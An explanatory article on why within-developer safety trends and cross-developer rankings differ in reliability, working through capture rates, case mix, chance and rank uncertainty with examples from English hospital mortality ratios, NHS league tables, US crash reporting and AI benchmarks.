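# Safety trends within one developer and comparisons between developers as grounds for regulation

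## What a trend within one developer shows and what a comparison between developers shows

A safety figure is the rate of unwanted events in an activity, such as deaths per thousand operations, crashes per million miles or harmful answers per million conversations. Regulators use such figures to judge hospitals, developers of self-driving cars and, more recently, developers of AI models. A regulator cannot judge a developer from a single figure without comparing it with something.

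A developer's safety figure can be compared with the developer's own earlier figures, with other developers' figures, or with a fixed standard. The first comparison gives a within-developer trend, which is the change from one period, or one version of the product, to the next. The second is a cross-developer comparison, which uses the same named figure for each developer and often takes the form of a ranking. A fixed standard is a level set independently of the developers being judged, such as a legal limit or the crash rate of human drivers.

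In most fields, organisations collect their own safety figures, each using its own definitions and methods of detecting events. These figures can be a reliable guide to whether one organisation is improving but a poor guide to which organisation is safest. Simple arithmetic shows why, and also when the trend within one organisation is unreliable.

### The capture rate

The capture rate is the share of true safety events that a developer's definitions and detection turn into reported events. In the simplest model,

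reported rate = capture rate × true rate.

Divide this year's reported rate by last year's. If the capture rate stayed the same, it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves the ratio of the true rates. The trend is then correct even if the developer misses most of its events, and even if nobody knows how many it misses. Now divide developer A's reported rate by developer B's. The two capture rates belong to different organisations, so there is no reason for them to cancel:

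A's reported rate ÷ B's reported rate = (A's capture rate ÷ B's capture rate) × (A's true rate ÷ B's true rate).

Suppose the events are harmful answers per million conversations, and both developers really do improve by a fifth.

| | True rate | Capture rate | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first year | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| A, second year | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| B, first year | 15 | 40% | 6.0 |
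| B, second year | 12 | 40% | 4.8 |
| B, second year, with better detection | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |

With constant capture rates, both trends correctly show a fall of 20%, but the ranking is wrong in both years. B looks a third safer than A when it is actually 50% more dangerous, because A's capture rate is 2.25 times B's while B's true rate is only 1.5 times A's. The more dangerous developer looks safer whenever the ratio between the capture rates is larger than the ratio between the true rates and the more dangerous developer has the lower capture rate. An audit that measured both capture rates would correct the ranking, since 9 divided by 0.9 is 10 for A and 6 divided by 0.4 is 15 for B.

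The last row of the table shows the danger of trusting trends too readily. B installs better monitoring and now catches 60% of its events, so its reported rate rises by 20%, from 6 to 7.2, in a year when its true rate fell by 20%. The same change makes the ranking more accurate, because B's reported rate now equals A's instead of being lower. Conversely, if B's true rate had stayed at 15 while the share of events it caught fell from 40% to 30%, its reported rate would have fallen by a quarter without B becoming any safer.

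B has a real counterpart in hospitals. In *Quality of traditional surveillance for public reporting of nosocomial bloodstream infection rates* (2010), Lin, Hota and colleagues compared two counts of the bloodstream infections that patients acquire through a central line, a tube into a large vein, in 20 intensive care units at four medical centres. Each centre's own infection staff made the first count, using the definitions of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A computer algorithm made the second, applying the same adaptation of those definitions to every centre. The centre with the lowest rate by its own staff's count, 2.4 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use, had the highest rate by the algorithm, 12.6. If the algorithm was right, that centre's staff counted about a fifth of its infections. All four centres used the same written definitions,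 but this did not make their staff count infections the same way.

The study also compared the staff's infection rates with the algorithm's within each institution. Across units and periods, the correlation between the two was 0.83 at one centre, 0.76 at another, 0.50 at the third and 0.10 at the fourth, against 0.34 for all four together. These estimates are imprecise, and the margins of error for the third and fourth centres include zero. Still, the staff's count was a fair guide to where and when infections were more common at the first two centres, and close to useless at the fourth. So a regulator who assumes a constant capture rate will be right about some institutions and wrong about others.

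Some errors add to a figure instead of scaling it. Suppose A's monitoring raises three false alarms per million conversations, whatever the true rate. True rates of 10 and 8 per million are then reported as 13 and 11. The difference is still 2 per million, but the percentage fall is about 15% instead of 20%. The change should therefore be calculated as a ratio when monitoring misses events and as a difference when it raises false alarms. Real figures usually contain both errors, as in tests of AI models where whoever decides which answers are unsafe errs in both directions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems with the same true rate of 50% score 46% and 60%. If both errors stay constant, the reported change equals the capture rate times the true change, so the trend's direction is correct but its size may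 not be. A ranking of developers can still be in the wrong order, because their errors may differ.

A fixed standard removes the comparison with other developers, but the result still depends on the capture rate. With a limit of 7.5 reported events per million, B passes in the first year despite a true rate of 15, double the limit. A fails in the first year and passes in the second, when its true rate of 8 is still above the limit. People also have to agree on the level of the standard. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, a paper on the statistics of comparing schools and hospitals, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) thought agreement on "absolute" standards possible in some cases, such as immunisation, but expected similar statistical problems there.

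### What breaks a trend and what breaks a ranking

A trend can go wrong in this way only if a change in definition, detection, sample or test makes earlier and later figures incomparable. Such a change is called a break in the series.

Changes in definitions are easiest to see when a regulator rewrites its rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, collects crash reports from companies that make or operate automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a version of the rules that took effect in June 2025 added a property damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated driving systems. A company's crash count could therefore have fallen that summer even if its cars drove no differently. This break is easy to notice because NHTSA keeps the older reports in a separate archive, whereas a developer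 that quietly changes its own internal definition leaves no such record.

Case mix is the make-up of what an organisation handles, such as how sick its patients are, how hard its roads are to drive or how risky the requests it receives are. Suppose a car developer has 5 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 20 on hard ones, and drives half its miles on each. Its overall rate is 12.5. The next year it drives only a fifth of its miles on hard roads, and the overall rate drops to 8, a fall of 36%, although the cars are as likely to crash on either kind of road as before. Statisticians adjust for this by working out how many events to expect from the mix of cases and comparing the actual number with that.

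Adjustment creates opportunities for gaming. The New York State health department published death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. After the programme began, hospitals recorded congestive heart failure in a much larger share of these patients, 7.6% in 1991 compared with only 1.7% two years earlier. Every extra risk factor on a patient's record raises the expected number of deaths and so lowers the adjusted rate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter treat the rise in reported heart failure as an obvious example of gaming. Some of it may have been honest, since hospitals had less reason to record the condition before anyone adjusted for it, but more complete records and padded records both make surgery look safer than it did two years earlier.

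A ranking of organisations can be wrong even if nothing changes over time, because the organisations may have differed from the start, for example in how they define what they count. Scottish hospital figures counted deaths within 30 days of admission, because Scotland could link hospital records to later deaths. American figures counted deaths in hospital, because the United States had no routine linkage of that kind. Californian hospitals reportedly tended to discharge some patients early, and if those patients died within the 30 days, their deaths did not count against the hospital. Nobody could use these figures to rank a Scottish hospital against a Californian one on mortality, though each series might be usable by itself.

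Exposure, the amount of activity in which events could occur, matters just as much. Companies that report crashes to NHTSA don't have to say how many vehicles they run or how far the vehicles travel, so a company with a large fleet may report more crashes because it drives more. NHTSA adds that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call, which is the same difference as between A and B. Exposure can also distort a trend in raw counts when a developer's fleet is growing, but the developer usually knows its own mileage and can divide by it.

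Organisations often differ greatly in case mix. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter discuss examination results for 21,654 students at 325 English schools and colleges, both as raw averages and adjusted for the students' earlier results. For students in the middle range of earlier results, the correlation between the raw averages and the adjusted estimates was only 0.59. Some schools with high raw averages did poorly after adjustment, and some with low raw averages did well. Adjustment may even show that there is no single ranking. One school may get better results from weak students and another from strong ones, so which school is better depends on the student. Two AI models would pose the same difficulty if one handled medical questions more safely and the other handled chemical questions more safely.

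Selective reporting is another common fault. An institution can turn away difficult cases or publish only favorable results. If a developer consistently leaves out the same share of bad cases, the effect partly cancels in its own trend, as with any constant capture rate, but a comparison between developers favors whichever one leaves out the most.

### Chance and regression to the mean

Even if definitions, detection, exposure and case mix are all equal, two developers' counts of rare events can differ by chance. Suppose one developer has 20 events in a year, two-thirds more than another's 12. If events occur independently, the variance of a count equals its expected value, and the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. Here that is √32, or about 5.7, so the difference of 8 is about 1.4 standard errors. Analysts conventionally require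 about 2 before they treat a difference as more than chance. Two equally safe developers with 32 events between them would differ by at least 8 about one time in five.

The same calculation applies if 20 and 12 are one developer's events in two successive years. A fall of 40% on counts this small is weak evidence of improvement. With twice the exposure and the same rates, the counts would be 40 and 24, and the difference would be 2 standard errors. If events come in clusters, as when one faulty software release causes many at once, the uncertainty is larger than this calculation gives.

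More data reduce random error but do not correct for a difference in capture rates. In the example of A and B, the false ranking becomes statistically significant with far less data than A's real improvement does. The first-year ranking, 9 reported events per million against 6, reaches the conventional threshold with little more than 6 million conversations for each developer, while A's improvement, from 9 to 7.2, requires about 19 million a year. A low capture rate also reduces precision, because the developer records fewer events. B, which captures 40% of events, needs about 29 million conversations a year to confirm a fall that it could have confirmed with about 12 million had it captured them all.

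Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), in *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, object to the usual ways of reading such variation, naming three used in the British National Health Service: standards, league tables and significance tests. They illustrate the problem with five signatures whose variation suggests a single stable process of writing. Some might fall below a standard, one has to come last in a ranking, and a test might pick one out as different, yet searching for the cause of the "bad" signature would waste time. The objection is fair against rankings, which always produce a worst performer. It is less damaging to significance tests, which estimate how much variation to expect, though testing twenty equally safe developers at the usual 5% level will flag one of them on average.

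Chance also produces false trends systematically through regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad or good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If ten developers have the same true risk and each can expect 16 events a year, the unluckiest will typically record about 22. The next year its expected number is 16 again, so it will seem to have improved by more than a quarter. If a regulator issued a warning in between, the warning will seem to have worked. The luckiest developer will seem to have deteriorated. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is greater, and when someone follows up only the cases they selected for their first value. Regulators make this kind of selection when they single out the worst performers.

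Regression to the mean can account for a large part of what a policy seems to achieve. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, penalises hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Penalised hospitals improved in the programme's first year, but Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* that regression to the mean explained between 74.3% and 86.5% of the change. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* puts the share lower for 2016 to 2019, at 35% to 48% depending on the medical condition, and still finds an association with the incentives after adjusting for it. Even by these lower estimates, a third or more of the apparent improvement would have appeared without better care. Comparing against an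 average of several earlier periods, rather than one bad year, reduces the problem because luck affects an average less.

### Why ranks are less certain than scores

A developer's rank depends on its own score and everyone else's, so chance errors in any of the scores can change it. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998) illustrates this with three imaginary clinics. Their observed success rates are 4%, 5% and 6%, with 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 5%, 3 to 7% and 3 to 10%. A computer draws a plausible true rate for each clinic, ranks the three, and repeats this 10,000 times. The clinic with the lowest observed rate comes last in 74% of the draws and first in 9%. The clinic with the highest observed rate comes first in 70%, and the middle clinic comes second in only 55%.

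They then applied the method to 52 real British clinics. The clinics did differ, and 18 had success rates whose confidence intervals excluded the national average. Yet only one could be placed confidently in the bottom quarter, and only five in the top quarter. Bourne Hall, with 1,315 treatments, ranked 25th from the bottom, but its true rank could have been anything from 15th to 36th. Southmead General Hospital, sixth from the top with 82 treatments, could not be placed confidently even in the top half. Changes in rank were less reliable still as a measure of progress. The Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places in a year because its success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, which was within the range of chance. The ranks did contain some information, since the correlation between one year's order and the next was 0.65, but much less than a reader of the list would suppose.

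Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had found the same with individual surgeons. They took the first 17 names from New York's table of 87 surgeons. Adjusted death rates among the 17 ranged fivefold, from 1.04% to 5.45%, yet they could tell for only five surgeons whether they belonged in the upper or lower half of the group. In a single year, 46% of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other, compared with about 50% if the order were random. Other researchers took this movement as a sign that the adjustment for illness was poor. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought this explanation unnecessary, because surgeons of broadly similar skill will change places whatever the adjustment.

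Some schools in one local authority differed detectably in their average examination results over two years, but the two statisticians could not distinguish any school from any other by its change from 1993 to 1994. Research on trends of up to five years had given the same result. Chance error would also limit a regulator who ranked developers by percentage improvement. This ranking is sound in principle and avoids the problem of A and B, because a constant capture rate cancels within each developer, but it combines the chance errors of four figures instead of two and so needs more events.

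Even with 325 institutions and an adjustment for intake, about two-thirds of all possible pairs could not be distinguished. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that rankings could serve as "screening instruments" to pick out institutions at the extremes for closer study, but could not settle a judgment on any one institution.

League tables of AI models have the same defects. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which 173 models had scores. The benchmark measures ability, not safety, but the same statistics apply to any score that is a share of tests passed. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%. A model at the top of a long list has probably had some luck as well as skill, which is a form of regression to the mean, and the paper estimates that luck at 0.9 percentage points. Either leader could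 plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth, and the data do not settle the order within a leading group of 13 models. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points.

How certain a ranking looks also depends on which kind of chance the statistician counts. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, using 100 different wordings of the prompts. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models' ranks were clearly distinct. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from all the subjects that someone might have asked about, the ranks overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth, even though the answers and average scores were the same. Only the second analysis supports conclusions about subjects outside the test.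 A regulator who wants to know how models will behave with untested kinds of request therefore needs an analysis of that sort, and will get a less definite ranking from it.

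## Death ratios and league tables in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England provides hospital care through trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals. NHS England, which oversees the trusts, publishes a ratio that compares the deaths at each trust with the number expected given its patients, and it warns readers not to rank trusts by this ratio. Since September 2025, NHS England has also published a quarterly league table that ranks trusts.

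### From deaths to a ratio

The first figure is the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, or SHMI. According to NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*, the health department commissioned it after a 2011 national review of an older figure, the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio (HSMR). Each is a trust's observed deaths divided by its expected deaths.

To calculate the SHMI, analysts count the trust's patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, whatever the cause. A trust therefore gains nothing by sending dying patients home early. They then estimate each patient's chance of dying from national records of patients with similar diagnoses, adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency. The sum of these chances is the expected number of deaths. If a thousand patients each have a 3% chance of dying,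 the expected number is 30, and if 33 die the trust's SHMI is 33/30, or 1.10. The expected number only describes what would happen to such patients at the average rates for England, so the three extra deaths cannot be read as three avoidable ones.

The last step is to decide which ratios are unusual. The average trust has about 2,400 deaths a year. If chance were the only source of variation, the standard deviation of its ratio would be about 1/√2,400, or 0.02, and 95% of such trusts would have ratios between 0.96 and 1.04. But ratios vary by more than chance, partly because no model captures everything about a trust's patients. The Health and Social Care Information Centre's *SHMI specification* (2015) sets wider 95% control limits to allow for this extra variation, which statisticians call over-dispersion. A trust inside the limits has a number of deaths "as expected", meaning its ratio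 is within the usual spread for English trusts.

NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* for 2025 covers 118 trusts, with 9.3 million discharges and about 285,000 deaths. Nine trusts had more deaths than expected, eight had fewer and 101 were within the expected range. Four of the nine high trusts had also been high in 2024, and seven of the eight low ones had also been low. Luck alone would rarely put the same trusts outside the range two years running, so the ratio reflects a lasting difference between trusts. That difference could be in the quality of care or in how fully trusts record patients' illnesses.

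NHS England tells readers to treat a high ratio as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, not as proof of poor care. A normal or low ratio, it says, does not prove good care. It also says that "it is inappropriate to rank trusts according to their SHMI."

### Equal care, unequal ratios

The reason for this ban is arithmetical, and it would remain even if every record were perfect and chance played no part. The ban applies even though the expected deaths are meant to allow for differences between patients.

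Suppose that, nationally, 1% of low-risk hospital patients and 10% of high-risk ones die. Two trusts differ only in case mix. At both, 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk ones die, so a patient of either kind is equally safe at either trust.

| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trust | 900 | 100 | 18 + 10 = 28 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 1.47 |
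| Second trust | 100 | 900 | 2 + 90 = 92 | 1 + 90 = 91 | 1.01 |

The first trust seems to have a serious problem and the second seems average. Both have twice the national death rate among low-risk patients, but low-risk patients account for 9 of the first trust's 19 expected deaths and only 1 of the second's 91. In general, the ratio is a weighted average of how a trust does with each kind of patient, relative to the national rate:

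ratio = sum over patient types of (share of the trust's expected deaths × trust's death rate ÷ national death rate).

For the first trust this is 9/19 × 2 + 10/19 × 1 = 28/19. Each trust's weights come from its own patients, so the two ratios are averages with different weights.

The ranking can even put a more dangerous trust ahead of a safer one. A third trust with the same mix of patients as the second and death rates of 3% and 11% would be more dangerous than the first trust for both kinds of patient. Yet it would have 3 + 99 = 102 deaths against 91 expected, a ratio of 1.12, and would rank well ahead of the first trust, whose ratio is 1.47.

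Each ratio is still a valid comparison between a trust's deaths and the number expected if its own patients had died at national rates. The first trust had nine more deaths than expected, and somebody should find out why. But the ratios of 1.47 and 1.01 do not show that the second trust is safer.

Statisticians can avoid the problem with direct standardisation, which applies every trust's death rates to the same imaginary set of patients. If that set had 500 patients of each kind, both of the first two trusts would have 60 deaths against 55 expected, and both would score 1.09. But the method needs a reliable death rate for every kind of patient at every trust, and the second trust's rate for low-risk patients is based on only two deaths. There are well over a hundred diagnosis groups, each subdivided by age and other characteristics, so many trusts would have hardly any patients in some subgroups.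 The SHMI's method needs only each trust's total deaths and a national model, but the resulting scores aren't comparable between trusts. This matters less when trusts have similar patients. Two general hospitals in similar towns will be much closer in case mix than the trusts in the example.

### How a trust's own ratio can shift

The same arithmetic affects trends. If the first trust goes from 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients to 500 of each, its ratio drops from 1.47 to 1.09, although its death rate for each kind of patient has not changed. Adjusting for case mix therefore makes a trend reliable only if the mix stays fairly steady or the trust does about equally well or badly with all its patients.

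A trust's trend also depends on what other trusts do. Expected deaths come from average figures for England, which analysts re-estimate as new data arrive. If every trust cut its death rates by a tenth, expected deaths would eventually fall by a tenth too, and all the ratios would return to their starting values. A steady SHMI means that a trust has kept pace with hospitals across England, which may be getting safer or more dangerous.

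Changes in record-keeping can cause a sharper break in the series. Hospitals increasingly treat some emergency patients and send them home the same day. Many trusts used to record these patients as admissions, but some now submit the records to a separate emergency care dataset, which the SHMI excludes. NHS England warns that this move may raise a trust's SHMI. Suppose a trust has 2,400 deaths and 2,400 expected deaths. Its same-day patients account for 100 of the expected deaths but only 40 of the actual ones, because doctors correctly judged them well enough to go home. Without these patients, the trust has 2,360 deaths against 2,300 expected, so its ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.03 even though no patient is worse off. A trust that switches early also becomes harder to compare with one that has not yet switched.

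NHS England changed the method for all trusts in May 2024. It included patients with COVID-19 discharged since September 2021, excluded hospice sites within general hospital trusts and changed how it identifies a patient's main diagnosis. Errors in the data are also common. In the results for 2025, NHS England advised caution over six trusts with missing records and sixteen with many invalid diagnosis codes. One trust had both problems, so the warnings covered 21 of the 118 trusts. Trusts also merge. NHS England (2026) notes that University Hospitals Bristol and Weston took over neighbouring North Bristol in July 2026 and that the enlarged trust kept the acquiring trust's identification code, so anyone tracking that code over time will be combining figures from two different organisations.

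### What researchers found when they checked the ratios

Most of the research concerns the older HSMR, which works in much the same way. In *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2009), Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues tested an assumption behind the risk adjustment. The model adds the same amount of risk for a recorded illness wherever the patient is treated, which is fair only if the record means the same thing in every hospital. They checked whether each risk factor had the same relation to death in four West Midlands hospitals, using about 286,000 admissions. The hospitals' ratios ranged from 88 to 140, where 100 is the expected level.

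For several factors it did not, and two of these had a plausible explanation in how hospitals work. One was an index of patients' other illnesses, which some hospitals recorded more fully than others. The other was emergency admission, and hospitals differ in how readily they admit people who are not very ill.

An example shows how incomplete records distort the ratio. Two hospitals each treat 400 patients with a chronic illness, who have a 10% risk of death, and 600 without one, who have a 2% risk. Each hospital has 52 deaths, the number expected from these risks. The first hospital records every chronic illness and has a ratio of 1.00. The second records only half of them, so 200 of its chronically ill patients are counted as low-risk, which lowers its expected deaths to 36 and raises its ratio to 1.44. Mohammed and his co-authors concluded that adjusting for factors such as chronic illness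 could add to the bias that adjustment is meant to remove.

Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, whose unit at Imperial College London produced the HSMR, answered the general criticism in 2011 with *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratios: Sensitivity Analyses on the Impact of Coding*. They recalculated the ratios in several ways, for instance without adjusting for other illnesses. The new ratios correlated with the old at above 0.8, and most hospitals' figures changed little. Leaving out emergency patients who went home alive the same day made the least difference. That is mildly reassuring about the recent change in the SHMI, although they left those patients out at every hospital and the SHMI change has reached only some. But differences of up to 10 points were common, and a significant minority of hospitals moved across a control limit. The overall pattern was therefore fairly robust, but the judgment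 of a particular hospital near the limit could depend on a technical choice.

Evidence from the United States is less favourable. Massachusetts wanted to know whether it should publish a death ratio for whole hospitals, and gave four commercial suppliers of such ratios the same records of 2.5 million discharges between 2004 and 2007. Shahian, Wolf and colleagues (2010) compared the results in *Variability in the Measurement of Hospital-wide Mortality Rates*. The four methods included between 28% and 95% of the discharges. The correlation between two methods' predicted risks of death for individual patients ranged from 0.46 to 0.70. In 2006, at least one method found higher than expected mortality at 28 hospitals, and for 12 of these at least one other method found it lower than expected. A regulator that used one supplier's method throughout would have had a consistent series for each hospital,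 but no good reason to trust its results over those of another supplier.

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) tested more directly whether hospitals with high ratios give worse care. Trained doctors read the case records of 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 34 English trusts, 3,400 in all, and judged whether each death had at least a 50% chance of having been avoidable. They judged that 3.6% did. This share was hardly any higher at trusts with higher ratios. An HSMR of 115 instead of 105 was associated with an increase of 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). The result for the SHMI was about the same.

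If the ten extra deaths between a ratio of 105 and a ratio of 115 had all been avoidable, the avoidable share would have risen by more than eight percentage points. Even the top of the study's confidence interval for that rise is less than a tenth as large. Because 100 deaths per trust yield only three or four avoidable ones, the study's estimate for any single trust is very imprecise. But its results across 34 trusts are strong evidence against assuming that excess deaths are caused by bad care.

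The low share of avoidable deaths also suggests why the ratio is so insensitive to differences in avoidable deaths between trusts. A trust with exactly twice the usual number of avoidable deaths would have 103.6 deaths for every 100 at an average trust. Its ratio of about 1.04 would be at the edge of what chance alone would produce at a trust of average size, and well within the wider official limits, so the trust would not be flagged.

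Hogan and colleagues' figures also contain a doubtful trend. Reviewers judged 5.2% of deaths avoidable in the ten trusts reviewed for 2009, and 3.0% in the 24 reviewed for 2012–13. Care may have improved, but the trusts were different, the review form had changed slightly, and the researchers thought that reviewers might have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues.

### Mid Staffordshire and the Keogh review

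The best argument for death ratios comes from Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands. In 2007 the company Dr Foster published an HSMR of 127 for the trust, or 27% more deaths than expected. The trust's managers put this down to poor record-keeping. In February 2008 the regulator Monitor granted the trust foundation status, a mark of approval that brought more independence. The Healthcare Commission, which then inspected hospitals, had meanwhile noticed a series of mortality alerts, and it began an investigation in March. Its 2009 report described dreadful emergency care. There were too few nurses and doctors, and receptionists with no clinical training decided how urgently patients needed attention.

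Mid Staffordshire was one of the four hospitals in Mohammed's 2009 study. The statistical objections were sound, but the care was still terrible. Managers could have had the wards inspected without first settling whether the true ratio was 127 or 110. However, newspapers reported the excess as hundreds of patients killed by the hospital, a claim the ratio could not support. Robert Francis, the barrister who led two inquiries into the trust, found it unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from the figures.

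After the second inquiry, in 2013, the government asked Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the NHS, to review other trusts with persistently high mortality. Keogh chose 14 that had been outliers for two years in a row, five by the SHMI and nine by the HSMR. Requiring two years made it less likely that a trust was selected through bad luck. Teams that included doctors, nurses and patients studied each trust's other data, spent days on the wards, interviewed staff and held public meetings. They later returned unannounced. The judgment on each trust came from these visits. Eleven of the 14 went into special measures, a regime of outside supervision.

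The two ratios used to choose the hospitals for review had produced completely different lists of outliers, and Keogh called it "clinically meaningless and academically reckless" to use them to count avoidable deaths. Hogan's group carried out its larger study at Keogh's request.

The review had no comparison group, so the result of 11 out of 14 doesn't establish how well the ratios identified failing trusts. Nobody sent similar teams to 14 trusts with ordinary ratios, and the inspectors knew that they were visiting hospitals with high mortality and would have been looking for trouble. If half of all trusts would have failed such a visit, the ratios were a modest help in choosing where to go, but if only one in ten would have failed, they were an excellent guide. The review does show that an inaccurate ratio can still be useful for deciding where to inspect, because a false alarm leads to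 an unnecessary inspection, while a false ranking can damage a trust's reputation.

### How the league tables rank trusts

The tables introduced in September 2025 cover much more than deaths. They rank 205 trusts on about 30 measures, mostly of waiting times, emergency and cancer care, finance and staffing. The *NHS Oversight Framework*, NHS England's official guide to the tables, describes three of them, one for acute trusts, which run general and specialist hospitals, one for mental health and community trusts, and one for ambulance services.

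NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* scores each trust from 1.00 (best) to 4.00 (worst) on each measure. Where there is a target, every trust that meets it scores 1.00, the best of the others scores 2.00, and the rest are spread between 2.00 and 4.00 in order of performance. A trust that narrowly misses a target therefore scores at least a full point worse than one that meets it. Where there is no target, NHS England spreads all the trusts evenly between 1.00 and 4.00, so the average score will be about 2.5 every quarter, however much the whole service improves.

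NHS England averages each trust's scores and places the trust in one of four segments based on the result, with segment 1 the best and segment 4 the worst. In 2025/26 each segment held a quarter of the trusts before NHS England applied a financial override, which keeps any trust with a deficit out of segments 1 and 2. The league table ranks trusts by segment and uses the average score only to order trusts within a segment. A trust in deficit with an excellent score of 1.60 therefore ranks below a solvent one with a mediocre 2.30. In the first quarter of that year, 120 of the 205 trusts met the conditions for the override, though it made no difference to those already in segments 3 and 4.

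The UK government's *Landmark NHS league tables launched to drive up standards* promised the best trusts more autonomy, including freedom to reinvest their surpluses in equipment and buildings. Trusts at the bottom would get more support and scrutiny, and senior managers of persistently failing trusts could have their pay docked. A trust's segment helps decide whether it enters the Provider Improvement Programme, a new scheme for trusts in difficulty, but HTN's *NHS Oversight Framework for 2025/26 sets out changes to assessment* (2025) reports that NHS England will also consider the trust's capability.

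The framework guards against one of the problems with the capture rate. NHS England leaves some patient safety measures out of the score because a high figure might come from "a more open reporting culture rather than more unsafe practice". It publishes these measures for discussion only, so a high place in the table is weaker evidence of safety than a patient might assume.

The league tables are weaker at handling missing data. If a trust submits nothing for a measure, NHS England leaves that measure out of the trust's average. For example, an acute trust might have 35 measures, an average of 2.38 and the worst possible score of 4 on one of them. Without that measure its average would be (2.38 × 35 − 4) ÷ 34, or 2.33, which would move it from segment 3 to segment 2 under the 2026/27 thresholds. NHS England says it will investigate when reporting stops and disclose any meaningful effect on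 a trust's score, so a trust could not easily withhold data unnoticed. Losing the same data through an accidental computer failure would change the average by the same amount.

### Movement between quarters

Publishing a table every quarter encourages readers to look for trusts that have risen or fallen. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* summary for the second quarter of 2025/26 listed 38 trusts that had moved to a different segment. The summaries for the third and fourth quarters listed 42 and 54.

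| Change between quarters of 2025/26 | Trusts that changed segment | Of these, because of the financial override | Trusts with a significant change in average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First to second | 38 | 6 | 17 |
| Second to third | 42 | 8 | 15 |
| Third to fourth | 54 | 6 | 18 |

The last column comes from a test that NHS England applies to each trust's change in average score. The test flags changes outside 95% limits and allows for the number of measures, because an average of fewer measures varies more. Only eight of the 38 trusts that changed segment in the second quarter did so because of a significant change in score. Another 24 moved without one, typically because they were close to a boundary, and nine had a significant change but stayed in the same segment. If the limits are accurate, about ten of the 205 trusts would fall outside them by chance each quarter, so chance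 probably explains some of the 15 to 18 significant changes. NHS England advises against using segments to judge improvement, and said it would review the 24 trusts individually before changing how it supported them.

Some of the significant changes had little to do with care. The score of Oxleas, a mental health and community trust in south-east London, worsened by 0.54 points in the second quarter, one of the largest deteriorations, because a change in how it reported waits in certain specialties lengthened its official waiting list. Oxleas still moved up a segment that quarter, because its finances no longer triggered the override. Neither result showed whether treatment there had changed. Birmingham Community Healthcare's score improved by 0.37 points after it submitted complete data for a measure that NHS England could not use the quarter before.

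Ranks moved even more. HSJ's *Biggest climbers and fallers in trust league table* reported that six acute trusts rose or fell by at least 30 places in the last quarter of the year. NHS England's *Acute trust league table Q3 2025/26* ranked The Royal Marsden, a specialist cancer trust, first with a score of 1.29, and a later edition of the *Acute trust league table* ranked it sixth with 1.74.

NHS England publishes a confidence interval for each trust's rank, and its guide gives the example of a trust near the top of the table whose rank could be anywhere from 3rd to 90th. The interval is so wide because the trust does very well on some measures and badly on others. This method treats the chosen measures as a sample of those NHS England might have chosen, as Neuhof and Benjamini's second analysis of AI models does. The guide also says that a higher rank does not make a trust "better", that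 the measures cover different periods, and that comparing a small rural trust with a city teaching hospital is not always fair. Specialist trusts held the top seven places in the third-quarter table. Many specialist hospitals have no emergency department, so emergency waiting times cannot lower their rank.

### Critics, and the first figures a year apart

The critics object mainly to giving a whole trust one rank. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found no consistent relationship between a trust's rank on emergency department waits and its rank on waits for planned treatment or cancer diagnosis. A single rank also covers every hospital in a trust, and the Manchester trust has ten. Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) added that the tables leave out many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival, and give weight to finance, which is of little use to someone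 choosing a hospital. In Digital Health's *Warning that NHS league tables must not be ‘instruments of blame’*, Hayley Grafton, who chairs a panel of senior nurses working in information technology, welcomed the tables as a step towards accountability but pointed out that many of the measures depend entirely on how trusts record their data.

Others worry about how the tables will affect behaviour. Elkeles and Taylor (2025), writing for the body that represents trusts, thought that carefully designed tables could help but that bad ones would lead to naming and shaming and to "closed organisational practices". Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that in July 2026 Thea Stein, the Nuffield Trust's chief executive, accepted the framework as an internal management tool but called for an end to the public tables, arguing that they obscured the quality of local services and created the conditions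 for gaming. These are predictions and judgments, and nobody has yet shown that trusts are gaming the tables, although the heart surgery records from New York suggest that some probably will.

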